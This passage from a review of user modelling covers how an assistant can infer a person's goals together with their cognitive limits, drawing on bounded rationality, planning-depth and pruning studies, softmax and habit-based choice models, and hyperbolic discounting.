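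Learning the planner also reduced the reward collected when the demonstrator was optimal. A program with an exact planner collected 98% of the maximum reward, while those with learned planners collected between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's errors outweighed the benefit of its flexibility, and recommended a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a known bias. Better networks may have changed that balance since 2019, but they can't remove the need for the extra assumptions.

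### Ways to break the deadlock

Varied situations help most when they separate explanations the assistant already considers plausible. The shortcut to café B did this by chance, but an assistant can also create such situations deliberately. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot picks actions that make the person's next move as informative as possible. But varied situations never rule out the contrarian twins, and learning from them requires assuming that the user plans the same way in each. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different mental shortcuts for different tasks.

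The joint assistant could instead ask the person on Monday evening which café they prefer. If people answer this question correctly nine times out of ten and the person says "B", the calculation is the same as for Tuesday's walk and gives 0.83 for "likes B" and 0.75 for "likes B and plans shallowly". The answer is evidence about the person's planning as well as their taste, because the assistant has to reconcile it with Monday's walk to A. But the figure of nine in ten is itself an assumption about the user, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

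Research on human cognition can supply a restricted family of user models that is more realistic than plain softmax. *More Than Irrational* uses such a family for memory. Its assistant knows how the environment works and assumes that the user's memory decays, but has to infer how fast. This makes the problem tractable, but it requires assuming that forgetting is what limits the user. Çelikok and colleagues explain that simpler families and informative priors make a model easier to identify, but a simpler family is also more likely to leave out the real user.

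Finally, researchers can check the inferred limits against evidence other than the behaviour used to infer them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fits a model with a single reward function and a planning depth that changes with the situation to people performing two simulated road tasks. The model imitated the participants more closely than a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Given what Shah and colleagues found, closer imitation alone would prove little about goals or limits. But the inferred depth also correlated with separate psychometric measures of the participants, and there would be no particular reason to expect this if the model had merely found a convenient way to fit the data. The evidence is still thin, and on the highway task the changes in depth were only weakly reproducible between training runs,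 with scores of 0.17 to 0.28. The paper suggests a stronger test in which the same person is put under time pressure. If the model has separated goals from limits correctly, the inferred depth should fall and the inferred reward function should stay the same.

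## What do bounded rationality and cognitive science say about human limits?

An assistant can infer goals and limits together only if its designer first restricts the kinds of user it considers, so the designer needs to know what limits real people have. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have studied these limits since the 1950s. They agree that people can't examine every option, but disagree about whether people make the best use of the thinking they can do or use rules of thumb that don't solve any optimisation problem. If people do make the best use of their thinking, a designer can calculate how someone will behave with an interface that nobody has built yet.

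### Satisficing

Economists traditionally described an "economic man" with stable preferences, extensive knowledge of the options, and enough computational skill to find the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon doubted that this was a sound basis for a theory of choice. He wrote in a 1953 draft of the paper that theories of rational choice differ mainly in what they take as given. The usual givens are the available options and their payoffs. Simon added the chooser's own limits, so part of the "environment" a person has to adapt to is inside the person.

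Simon's decision-maker *satisfices*, accepting the first option that reaches an *aspiration level* instead of searching for the best one. The textbook chapter *Rationality* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) gives the example of someone browsing a web shop with thousands of sneakers who soon finds a good pair for £40. A shopper who expected to pay £80 will probably buy them, while one who expected to pay £40 has less reason to stop looking. Aspiration levels can also rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not.

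In a sequel published in 1956, Simon turned to the external environment and imagined an animal that needs only food and can see only a short way ahead. How far the animal needs to see depends on how common food is. To use invented numbers, suppose one spot in 10,000 holds food, ten paths lead on from every spot, and the animal can make 50 moves before it starves. If it sees two steps ahead, each move brings 100 new spots into view, and it starves 61% of the time. If it sees three steps ahead, each move reveals 1,000 new spots, and it starves less than 1% of the time. But if food is ten times as common, seeing two steps ahead is enough to bring the risk below 1%.

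So the same limit can be disastrous in one environment and have almost no visible effect in another. In the café example, the shallow planner behaves exactly like a deep planner whenever both cafés are close.

### The best program for a given machine

Satisficing describes how people choose, but it doesn't explain where the aspiration level comes from or why a person should use that rule instead of another. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), credit Simon's work with descriptive value but argue that it produced no general account of how a limited agent ought to work. They distinguish four standards of rationality:

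| Standard | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best action at every instant | Working out the best action takes time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually find the action that was best when deliberation began | The answer can come far too late; a chess program might take $10^{50}$ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | Find the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision | Deciding what to think about can be harder than the original decision |
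| Bounded optimality | Run the best program that the machine can run | Somebody has to find that program |

Russell and Subramanian favour bounded optimality. For a machine $M$ and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, the best program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that $M$ can run, and $V$ is the average value of the outcomes when $M$ runs program $l$ in those environments. Slow thinking automatically lowers $V$ because the environment keeps changing while the machine computes.

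One of their examples has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine must act within 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure and gets 0.5. An observer who ignored the deadline would call this a mistake, since the 7-second procedure produces a better decision. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure has a 30% chance of finishing in time and is worth 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.25 on average, so it is still the better choice.

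The formula scores a program by its average performance over all the environments, so the best program can still make a poor choice in a particular case. This complicates the idea of a user's "error", because a habit that fails in one case may still belong to the best set of habits the person could have.

### Thinking as an expense

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) and Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) developed this idea as a theory of the mind, under the name computational rationality. The human mind takes the place of the machine, and the theory predicts that people do the best that such a mind can do in the environment they are used to. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) set out a closely related method called resource-rational analysis. As *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* explains, it derives models of people's strategies from the assumption that they use their limited cognitive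 resources rationally. In its simplest form, the method looks for the strategy

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big( \mathbb{E}[U(m)] - \mathbb{E}[C(m)] \Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ contains the mental strategies the person can carry out, $U(m)$ is the value of strategy $m$'s outcomes, and $C(m)$ is the mental effort it takes, measured in the same units. Cognitive limits can therefore enter the model in two ways. A strategy that needs more memory than the person has is missing from $\mathcal{M}$, while one that is possible but takes a lot of effort stays in $\mathcal{M}$ with a high $C(m)$.

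A small example shows how satisficing can follow from this formula. A person must choose between two routes and knows that the first is worth 5. The second is equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10, and they can find out which by thinking. Without thinking, they would take the first route, because the second is worth 0 on average. If they think first, they get 10 a quarter of the time and 5 otherwise, which averages 6.25. Thinking therefore gains them 1.25 on average, and they should do it only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than that to them. If the first route were worth 10, thinking would gain them nothing, because the second could not be better.

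If thinking costs 1, the person should accept a route worth 10 immediately but keep looking if they have only found one worth 5. If thinking costs 2, they should accept the route worth 5 as well. The person behaves as if they had an aspiration level set by the cost of thinking.

### How far ahead people look

The café example relied on limited planning depth, and board games provide some of the most precise measurements of this limit. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game similar to noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ possible unfinished positions, so players have plenty of room to plan.

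Their model of a player first gives the position a quick score by counting certain patterns of pieces. It then explores the most promising move, scores the positions that could follow, and repeats this while dropping branches that score badly. To make human-like mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and sometimes leaves out a pattern. The researchers fitted the model to each player's moves. In games between people, it correctly predicted 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to, well above chance. The squares the model considered also resembled those players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54.

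Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. They gained about 90 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Data from 1,000 users of a mobile app showed the same two changes. A user model fitted in someone's first week with a piece of software may therefore soon underestimate them.

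The researchers also tested the model under time pressure, as the study of simulated road tasks had proposed for models of foresight. They gave another thirty players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Players planned deeper when they had more time, as they should if the model is measuring how much they compute. But they did not play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper planning.

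The depth estimates, between 4 and 6 moves, are less reliable than the finding that depth increases with practice, which holds across a range of stopping rules. The estimates are higher than players' own reports and some earlier findings. The model often keeps searching after its decision has settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower numbers. Researchers can't tell from moves alone when a player stopped thinking.

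How far ahead people plan also depends on the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes gem-collecting puzzles that required one to eight steps of lookahead. At every level, the planner with the minimum depth needed best matched people's first plans. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people new to a game rely on quick simulations with little lookahead, and contrasts this with an expert model that searches about five moves deep. A user model that assigns each person one fixed planning depth will probably fail when the task changes.

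Greater effort alone may not explain why experts plan deeper. Researchers have long argued over whether expertise comes from deeper search or from recognising patterns. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) connect this debate to the four-in-a-row study by van Opheusden and colleagues, who think search and pattern recognition work together. Stronger players were better at reconstructing the relevant patterns from memory, which may let them evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead.

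### What people leave out

People also limit planning by ignoring parts of the problem, at any depth. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two exits, and volunteers won or lost a fixed number of points for taking each one. They made between two and eight moves per round, so they had up to $2^8 = 256$ routes to compare. Some exits carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group, but gave access to a later gain of 140. In the 140 group, volunteers could avoid the large loss without scoring less, because an equally good route always existed. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes included the large loss.

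Volunteers tended to stop evaluating a route when they came to a large loss. For example, if a route has a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140, and a person has an even chance of stopping the evaluation at the loss, the gain counts for half on average. The route then looks worth −30 instead of 40.

A model with a separate probability of stopping after large losses fitted the volunteers' choices better than one with a single stopping probability. The estimated probability was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 volunteers. Volunteers weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the large gain, but the evidence for pruning remained after the researchers accounted for this dislike of losses.

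The volunteers also pruned about as much when it lost them points as when it was harmless. Huys and colleagues therefore compare pruning to a reflex, triggered by the loss itself regardless of whether pruning helps. Volunteers with more symptoms of low mood pruned more, although all of them were healthy, so a user model might need to estimate pruning separately for each person. An assistant that missed this limit could wrongly conclude that someone who gives up on a program at its tedious set-up screen doesn't want what the program does, when they may want it badly.

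People can also simplify a problem before they start to search. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified version a *construal*. In their mazes, a construal $c$ is the set of obstacles that a person takes into account, and its value is

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|.$$

$\pi_c$ is the plan that would be best if the maze contained only the obstacles in $c$. $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in $c$. Each step in the maze lowers $U$ by 1, so considering an obstacle is worthwhile only if it saves more than about one step.

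In the first experiment, 161 participants each solved 12 mazes containing seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted these ratings. In a harder memory test, participants saw two possible obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The model also predicted their accuracy, including for relevant obstacles far from the best route.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people just remember what they look at or walk past. They showed the mazes to one new group as patterns, with no planning to do, and had another group follow a trail of "breadcrumbs" along the original participants' routes. The model still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered.

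Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good construals, which is a gap in their theory. Their program found the best construal by solving each maze for every possible subset of the seven obstacles, 128 in all. That is far more work than solving the full maze once, so people can't be saving effort by doing the same thing, and the researchers do not claim that they are. The mazes are also much simpler than most real tasks. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* extends the idea to driving, where a construal is the set of objects, such as other cars, that the driver takes into account.

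### Do people spend their effort well?

These experiments mostly measure planning indirectly, through moves or memories, and many different thoughts can lead to the same move. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced a more direct way to observe planning, which a later series of four experiments developed. Participants steer a cartoon spider across a web whose nodes hide gains and losses. They can click a node to uncover it, and each click stands for one act of thinking ahead. After each click they must wait three seconds, but they can stop clicking and start moving at any time.

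The first of the later experiments had eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks. The researchers computed the optimal strategy for a given cost per click, which is to click mostly on the route that looks best so far and stop once that route is far enough ahead of the others. The 95 participants did much the same, clicking on a route that looked best 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They earned 4.94 more points per round than random clicking would have, and only 0.92 fewer than the highest expected score for the same number of clicks.

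The second experiment changed where the large gains and losses could be. When they were always at the end of a route, participants tended to follow one route all the way before trying another. When they were always at the start, participants checked the beginnings of several routes first. Both approaches were close to optimal. In the third experiment, participants could click on nodes in any order. When large values could be anywhere, participants still worked forwards from the start 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the optimal strategy.

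People in the web task adapted to their environment much better than Huys's volunteers, possibly because the web displayed everything they had uncovered, so they had little to remember, while Huys's volunteers had to work through the routes in their heads. If so, a display that stores intermediate results might help a user plan better even if it gives no advice.

### A model of someone searching a menu

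Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes argued in 2022 that computational rationality can serve as a general theory of how people use interfaces. The textbook chapter by Hornbæk and colleagues illustrates this with someone looking for "Print" in a menu. The user can read only a small part of the menu at a time, so they have to decide where to look. The model treats this as a sequence of decisions:

- The state is the item that the user is looking at.
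- An action is a decision about where to look next, and a transition rule determines where the eyes land.
- Finding the target earns a reward of, say, 100, and every wrong item the user looks at costs 1.

A reinforcement learning program then practises on a simulated menu, typically over millions of attempts, until it learns a policy that earns a high reward, without being given a search strategy. If the items are in random order, the program learns to scan them systematically. If they are grouped by meaning, it learns to look at the first item of each group and skip to the next group if the target doesn't belong there.

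In a menu with three groups of four items, a user who reads from the top looks at an average of 5.5 wrong items before finding the target. If the first item is enough to identify the group, a user who skips the rest of each wrong group looks at an average of only 2.5. This predicted advantage depends on the limit on vision, because a user who could read the whole menu at a glance would not need to search.

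A designer can use such a model to predict how people will search a menu before anyone has used it. Similar models cover typing, where the user has to decide when to look at the keyboard and when to check the text for errors. Both tasks have obvious goals. Hornbæk and colleagues say that theories of rationality can make quantitative predictions when the user's environment and goals are well known, but that motives such as enjoyment are still hard to model. The chemist from the first section, who cannot say what a good molecule is, is therefore much harder to model than someone looking for "Print" in a menu.

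### Could any behaviour count as rational?

The main objection to computational rationality is that a theorist who can freely choose the goals, costs and limits can make any behaviour optimal. Even a satisficer maximises a reward that is 1 for every option at or above the aspiration level and 0 for everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards raises a closely related problem, and calling the planner "bounded" doesn't avoid it.

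A model of web search from Hornbæk and colleagues makes the problem concrete. Typing $W$ words takes time $W c_w$, where $c_w$ is the time per word. The benefit is $k \log_a(W+1)$, so every extra word improves the results by less than the one before. The best length is

$$W^* = \frac{k}{c_w \ln a} - 1.$$

The model fits people who type three words if the fraction equals 4, and people who type seven if it equals 8. Because $k$ and $a$ are free, no single query length could contradict the model. A better test is to have the same people use a device on which each word takes twice as long to type. If $k$ and $a$ stay the same, the fraction falls from 4 to 2, and people who used to type three words should type only one, a prediction that could easily be wrong.

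The best reply to the objection is therefore to set the costs and limits in one situation and test them in another. Before collecting data, Ho and colleagues set the cost at one unit per obstacle and registered their predictions. The web experiments showed that people change their search strategy when the environment changes. Recording clicks also gave the researchers many more chances to find their predictions wrong than recording only final choices would have.

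Designers can also use limits that have independent support. Liefooghe and van Maanen (2023), in *Three levels at which the user's cognition can be represented*, warn that a parameter in a user model may not correspond to a feature of the user's mind and always needs empirical validation. One of their examples is a flashcard program that estimates how quickly a learner forgets. It predicts when the learner's chance of recalling a fact will drop below a threshold, and tests them on that fact next. It also checks its estimates against response times. The underlying theory of memory has predicted accuracy and response times in many other experiments, so there is some reason to think the estimated rate reflects forgetting rather than, for instance, boredom.

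The objection still has some force. Participants in the web task worked forwards more than the optimal strategy did, so the researchers suggested that planning in another order takes extra mental effort, and added a forward bias to the model. Critics object to adding a new cost like this after a failed prediction. The forward bias also helped in a different task, in which people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices, but without it, a simple rule that considers the nearest stops first predicted people's behaviour better than the optimal strategy did.

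### Rules of thumb without optimisation

A rival school called ecological rationality, associated mainly with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, rejects the idea that people's strategies solve an optimisation problem. Its members identify the simple rules, or *heuristics*, that people actually use, and study which environments each one works well in. They argue that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the options and probabilities are known. In most of life these are unknown, so no optimum can be calculated, and a simple rule can do very well. It also seems odd to explain how people avoid hard calculations by assuming that they solve an even harder one, as the 128 versions of each maze illustrate.

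Defenders of resource-rational analysis reply that the theorist does the calculation, while the person may have learned a good strategy through practice. They also argue that a list of heuristics doesn't explain which one a person will use in a new situation. The web experiments tested this by comparing the optimal strategy with 48 heuristic models, built from three orders of search and every combination of four shortcuts. The optimal strategy predicted people's behaviour better than these heuristics in seven of the eight environments, despite having fewer adjustable parameters. This is good evidence, but participants knew all the options and how likely each reward was, and even Gigerenzer's school would expect optimisation to do well under those conditions. Reflexive pruning fits the heuristic view better.

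The choice between these views matters most to an assistant when it changes the user's situation, for example by rearranging a menu into groups. If the user adapts, a model of their goals and limits can predict the new search pattern, while a rule such as "reads from the top" will fail. But if reading from the top is a fixed habit, the rule will be right, and an assistant that expects the user to adapt will overestimate how much the new menu helps. A designer could include both kinds of user in the model and infer from behaviour which kind a user is, although the assistant would then need to see how the user responds to more than one layout.

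## How are cognitive limits written into a user model?

Designers can build a user's limits into different parts of the model, and each choice produces different mistakes. The user may value the options correctly but choose between them carelessly, or stick to a habit unless a change is worth the effort of thinking about it. They may also solve a slightly wrong version of the problem, stop planning early, or forget.

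### Noise in the final choice

The softmax choice rule places the cognitive limit in the final step, when the person picks an option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes each option as having a true utility, which the person perceives with some random noise. If the noise follows an extreme value distribution, picking the option that looks best produces exactly the softmax probabilities. The parameter $\beta$ is larger when the noise is smaller. The rule can represent differences in how careful people are, as well as the fact that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

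But the disturbances have the same spread in every situation. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out that the softmax probability of an action depends on its true value, not on how hard that value is to work out.

Suppose a traveller picks between a fast train and a cheap one, and the better choice is always worth 2 more to them. They choose correctly 98% of the time when the comparison is easy, but 55% of the time when it involves several changes and fare rules. If easy and hard choices are equally common, the best single value of $\beta$ is 0.59, which predicts 77% accuracy for both. An assistant that uses this value to learn whether the traveller prefers speed or savings treats every choice as evidence of 3.3 to 1, when an easy choice is evidence of 49 to 1 and a hard one only 1.2 to 1. Starting from even odds, after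 five hard choices that point the same way, the assistant's odds are about 366 to 1 when they should be less than 3 to 1.

$\beta$ doesn't reliably measure planning ability either. Jacob and colleagues fitted it to simulated maze-runners that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead and found no significant differences in $\beta$ between them.

A designer can let $\beta$ vary with the situation, which would fix the traveller example. But the best option would still always be the most likely one, and each mistake would still be independent of the last. In the café example, where people take the wrong road one time in ten, a softmax user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking it five mornings in a row, even though someone with a bad habit would take it every morning.

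*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) moves the randomness in a user model from single actions to whole policies. In the extreme case, one person in ten always takes the wrong road. Five walks to café A then give odds of only 9 to 1 that the person likes A, because the later walks add no evidence to the first. If each walk had an independent one-in-ten chance of error, the odds would be 59,049 to 1. The paper also warns that if softmax can't explain what people do when their reward is known, researchers can't use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone.

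Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object more broadly to treating people as noisy but unbiased. They want models of people to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task well but able to judge it competently with the right interface. A doctor might assess information from an AI system more carefully than the average user of a phone assistant. People also learn as they use a system, and their energy and motivation change. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, and they concede that simple models remain in use because they make learning tractable.

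Much of this criticism applies to a fixed $\beta$, and a designer could answer it by fitting $\beta$ separately for each person, setting and period. Bias would still be a problem, and users' learning may need its own model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies users who start out acting badly and improve, either by converging on a softmax policy or by shrinking their average regret towards zero. The paper proves that some methods of inferring such a user's goal have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

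### A price for departing from habit

People also act out of habit. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) builds this into the choice rule. The decision-maker starts from a default $p_0(a)$, the probability of taking each action $a$ without thinking, and the rule penalises departures from that default.

To find the right price, Ortega and Braun consider the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. They assume that this cost depends only on how probable the result was beforehand, that less probable results cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Halving a set of eight options three times must then cost the same as picking one of the eight directly. Only multiples of $-\log p$ meet these conditions. The user therefore chooses the probabilities $p$ that maximise

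$$F(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The first sum is the average utility. The second is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, p_0)$, the same measure of difference between policies as before, and $1/\beta$ is its price. To solve the problem, define

$$p^*(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} p_0(a')\,e^{\beta U(a')}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $U(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{p^*(a)}{p_0(a)} + \log Z\right]$. Substituting this into $F$ leaves

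$$F(p) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, p^*)\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never negative and equals zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best the user can do. If the user has no habits, the default $p_0$ is the same for every action, so it cancels and leaves the ordinary softmax rule.

Suppose a program suggests a change that is worth 2 to the user. Without thinking, they would accept it 10% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives $0.1e^2 / (0.1e^2 + 0.9) = 0.45$. Comparing this with other acceptance rates shows why it is the best compromise:

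| Probability of accepting | Average gain | Cost of departing from the default | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the default) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

At $\beta = 2$ the penalty on thinking is halved, and the probability rises to 0.86. Plain softmax would give 0.88 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.98 at $\beta = 2$. The difference matters when an assistant infers goals from behaviour. If it assumes plain softmax with $\beta = 1$ and the user accepts 45% of the time, it will infer that the user dislikes the change and values it at −0.2, when the low acceptance rate comes from habit.

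Ortega and Braun interpret $\beta$ as effort, roughly the number of options the user thinks of before choosing the best so far. If each try has a one in ten chance of bringing the change to mind, the user will have thought of it with probability 0.47 after six tries and 0.85 after eighteen. The user doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem to do this, which helps answer the objection that people with limited capacity can't be calculating their own best strategy. However, this process matches the formula only loosely. Going from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 2$ took about three times as many tries in this example, and the theorem linking the process to the formula guarantees close agreement only when effort is high and both nearly always pick the best option anyway.

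The default also helps with the duplicates problem. If an interface lists one option twice, the designer can split that option's default probability between the two copies, so its total share of choices stays the same. But if the designer can set the default freely, any goal can be made to fit the user's behaviour. At $\beta = 0$ the user just follows $p_0$, so a default copied from the user's behaviour fits it perfectly, whatever the goal. The model is then the indifferent planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The designer therefore needs separate evidence for the default, such as what the user did before the assistant was installed.

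Some people allow for their own future slips when they plan. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most algorithms that infer rewards assume the user behaves optimally, applies softmax to optimal long-run values, or follows "maximum causal entropy", which rewards the user for keeping their choices random. A user who applies softmax to optimal values plans as if they will never slip. Under maximum causal entropy, the user values a plan less if they might slip while carrying it out.

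For example, a shortcut leads to a junction where one turn is worth 10 and the other −10, while the main road is worth 9 whichever way the user turns. The shortcut is worth 10 to a user who always chooses the best turn. For a user with limited capacity, the value of a choice not yet made, after subtracting a penalty for thinking, is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and both turns equally likely by default, the shortcut is worth 8.6, so the user is more likely to take the main road. The paper describes this as a plausible picture of bounded rationality, since people with limited abilities probably avoid plans that one mistake would ruin.

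An information cost can also apply to learning about a situation before acting. Rawat and Rust describe work by Hoiles and colleagues in which the analyst infers both this cost and the reward from people's choices.

None of these penalties measures how long a computation takes. A chess player who thinks for an hour and then plays their usual move incurs no penalty, because they haven't departed from the default. Ortega and Braun leave the connection to running time and memory for future work, so the model still doesn't capture the traveller's trouble with complicated fares.

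### Sound reasoning about the wrong problem

A designer can also keep the choice rule and change the problem the user is solving. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) gives its simulated users a private version of the task. The users calculate each action's long-run value in this version but act in the real one.

In one of their tasks, the user manages stock and can't handle the full range of possible demand. They plan for a single figure instead:

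$$\hat d = \mu + \theta\sigma.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean demand, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\theta$ is the user's bias. A baker who sells an average of 20 croissants a day, with a standard deviation of 5, plans for 25 at $\theta = 1$ and throws a lot away. At $\theta = -1$, the same baker plans for 15 and turns customers away.

Planning around a single figure causes errors even when that figure is unbiased. If a missed sale costs three times as much as a leftover croissant, and demand follows a bell curve, the best number to bake is about 23. A baker with $\theta = 0$ plans for 20, which would be best only if the two mistakes cost the same. An assistant that assumes the baker has considered the whole range of demand will conclude that the baker doesn't much mind losing customers.

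In another task, the user plans a day trip from 100 places of interest, and some users refuse to consider anything more than 500 metres from their current route. Under softmax, a museum 600 metres away becomes more likely to be chosen as its value rises, but in a model with this limit, its value makes no difference until the route passes within 500 metres of it. An assistant using this model might first suggest somewhere halfway, to bring the museum within range.

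Users can also be wrong about what their own actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people act almost optimally for the world as they believe it to be, and infer those beliefs from tasks with known goals. One task isn't enough, because if someone only ever steers towards one target, the belief that every action leads there explains everything they do. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or favour beliefs that are close to the truth.

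The researchers tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out where the player expected each key press to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With the assistant, players landed more often and crashed less often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale. These results are indirect evidence about the players' beliefs, because the assistant also lowered the craft's average speed by 30%, and slower flight could help players whatever they believed.

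Reddy and colleagues also mention another explanation: players may know the physics but lack the capacity to plan with it, and so use a simplified version. The two explanations can predict identical play, but the right help depends on which is true, since explaining the physics would only be useful to someone who had it wrong.

### Donuts on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who have false beliefs and a bias in how they value the future. The bias is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, a person prefers \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's \$110 is discounted to \$55. The same person prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are \$3.44 and \$3.23. On day 30, the \$100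 is available immediately and the \$110 is a day away, so they switch to preferring the \$100.

The formula for the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$ at delay $d$ is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\right].$$

The next action $a'$ depends on what the person expects their future self to do. A *naive* person expects that self to keep today's point of view and discount from delay $d+1$. A *sophisticated* person knows that their future self will discount from delay 0 again. Both types choose by softmax, so their choices are still somewhat noisy.

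Imagine a person walking to a vegetarian café, with a donut shop on the shortest route. A donut is worth 10 when they eat it and −6 one step later, for a total of 4. Lunch at the café is worth 4 and then 8, for a total of 12. With $k = 1$, the values look like this:

| Where the person is | Donut shop | Café by the short route | Café by the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (3, 5 and 7 steps away) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
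| At the donut shop's door | 7.0 | 3.3 | – |

A naive person sets out for the café by the short route, reaches the donut shop and goes in. A sophisticated person predicts this and takes the long route, because it is worth 1.4 and the short route, which would end in a donut, is worth 1.3.

An observer who assumes only random noise can't easily explain either walk. Someone who wanted a donut had no reason to set out for the café, and someone who wanted the café had no reason to stop or take a detour. The naive explanation also narrows down how much the person values the café. If we multiply both of the café's values by $m$, the first walk happens only when $m$ is between about 0.7 and 2.1. If $m$ were lower, the person would never have set out for the café, and if it were higher, they would have resisted the donut.

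More explanations are possible when the observer may not know what the person believes. Perhaps the person on the long route was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. Evans and colleagues represent such beliefs as probabilities over states of the world, and infer them together with the person's utilities, discounting, type and noise. In one test, their program was given a record of someone who chose donuts on two days out of three. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because they had taken the long way round on the third day. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts.

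People's own explanations were similar. When 120 participants rated explanations for the two walks after seeing evidence that the walker liked the café, they gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it. But when another group wrote explanations without seeing that evidence, false beliefs and plain preferences were more common. When asked about a walker who had donuts on two days out of three, 54% of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is consistent with an even split.

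These experiments show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble a human observer's, which is a weaker result than showing that they are correct about the person observed. Evans and colleagues list a better standard as a priority for future work. The model also treats the undiscounted totals as the person's true preferences, a normative assumption that the person at the donut shop's door might disagree with.

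### Limited computation and faulty memory

Models of limited computation assume that the user stops planning early, and so gets easy problems right and hard ones wrong. They explain these mistakes mainly by a limited planning budget rather than by noise. Unlike a discount, which a large enough reward can always outweigh, a planning horizon excludes everything beyond it from the user's calculation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* softens this cut-off by giving the user a rough estimate of everything past it. Jacob and colleagues infer the planning budget from behaviour. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models people who replan at every step with a limited search and then choose by softmax, with separate parameters for how much a person works out and how often they slip when choosing.

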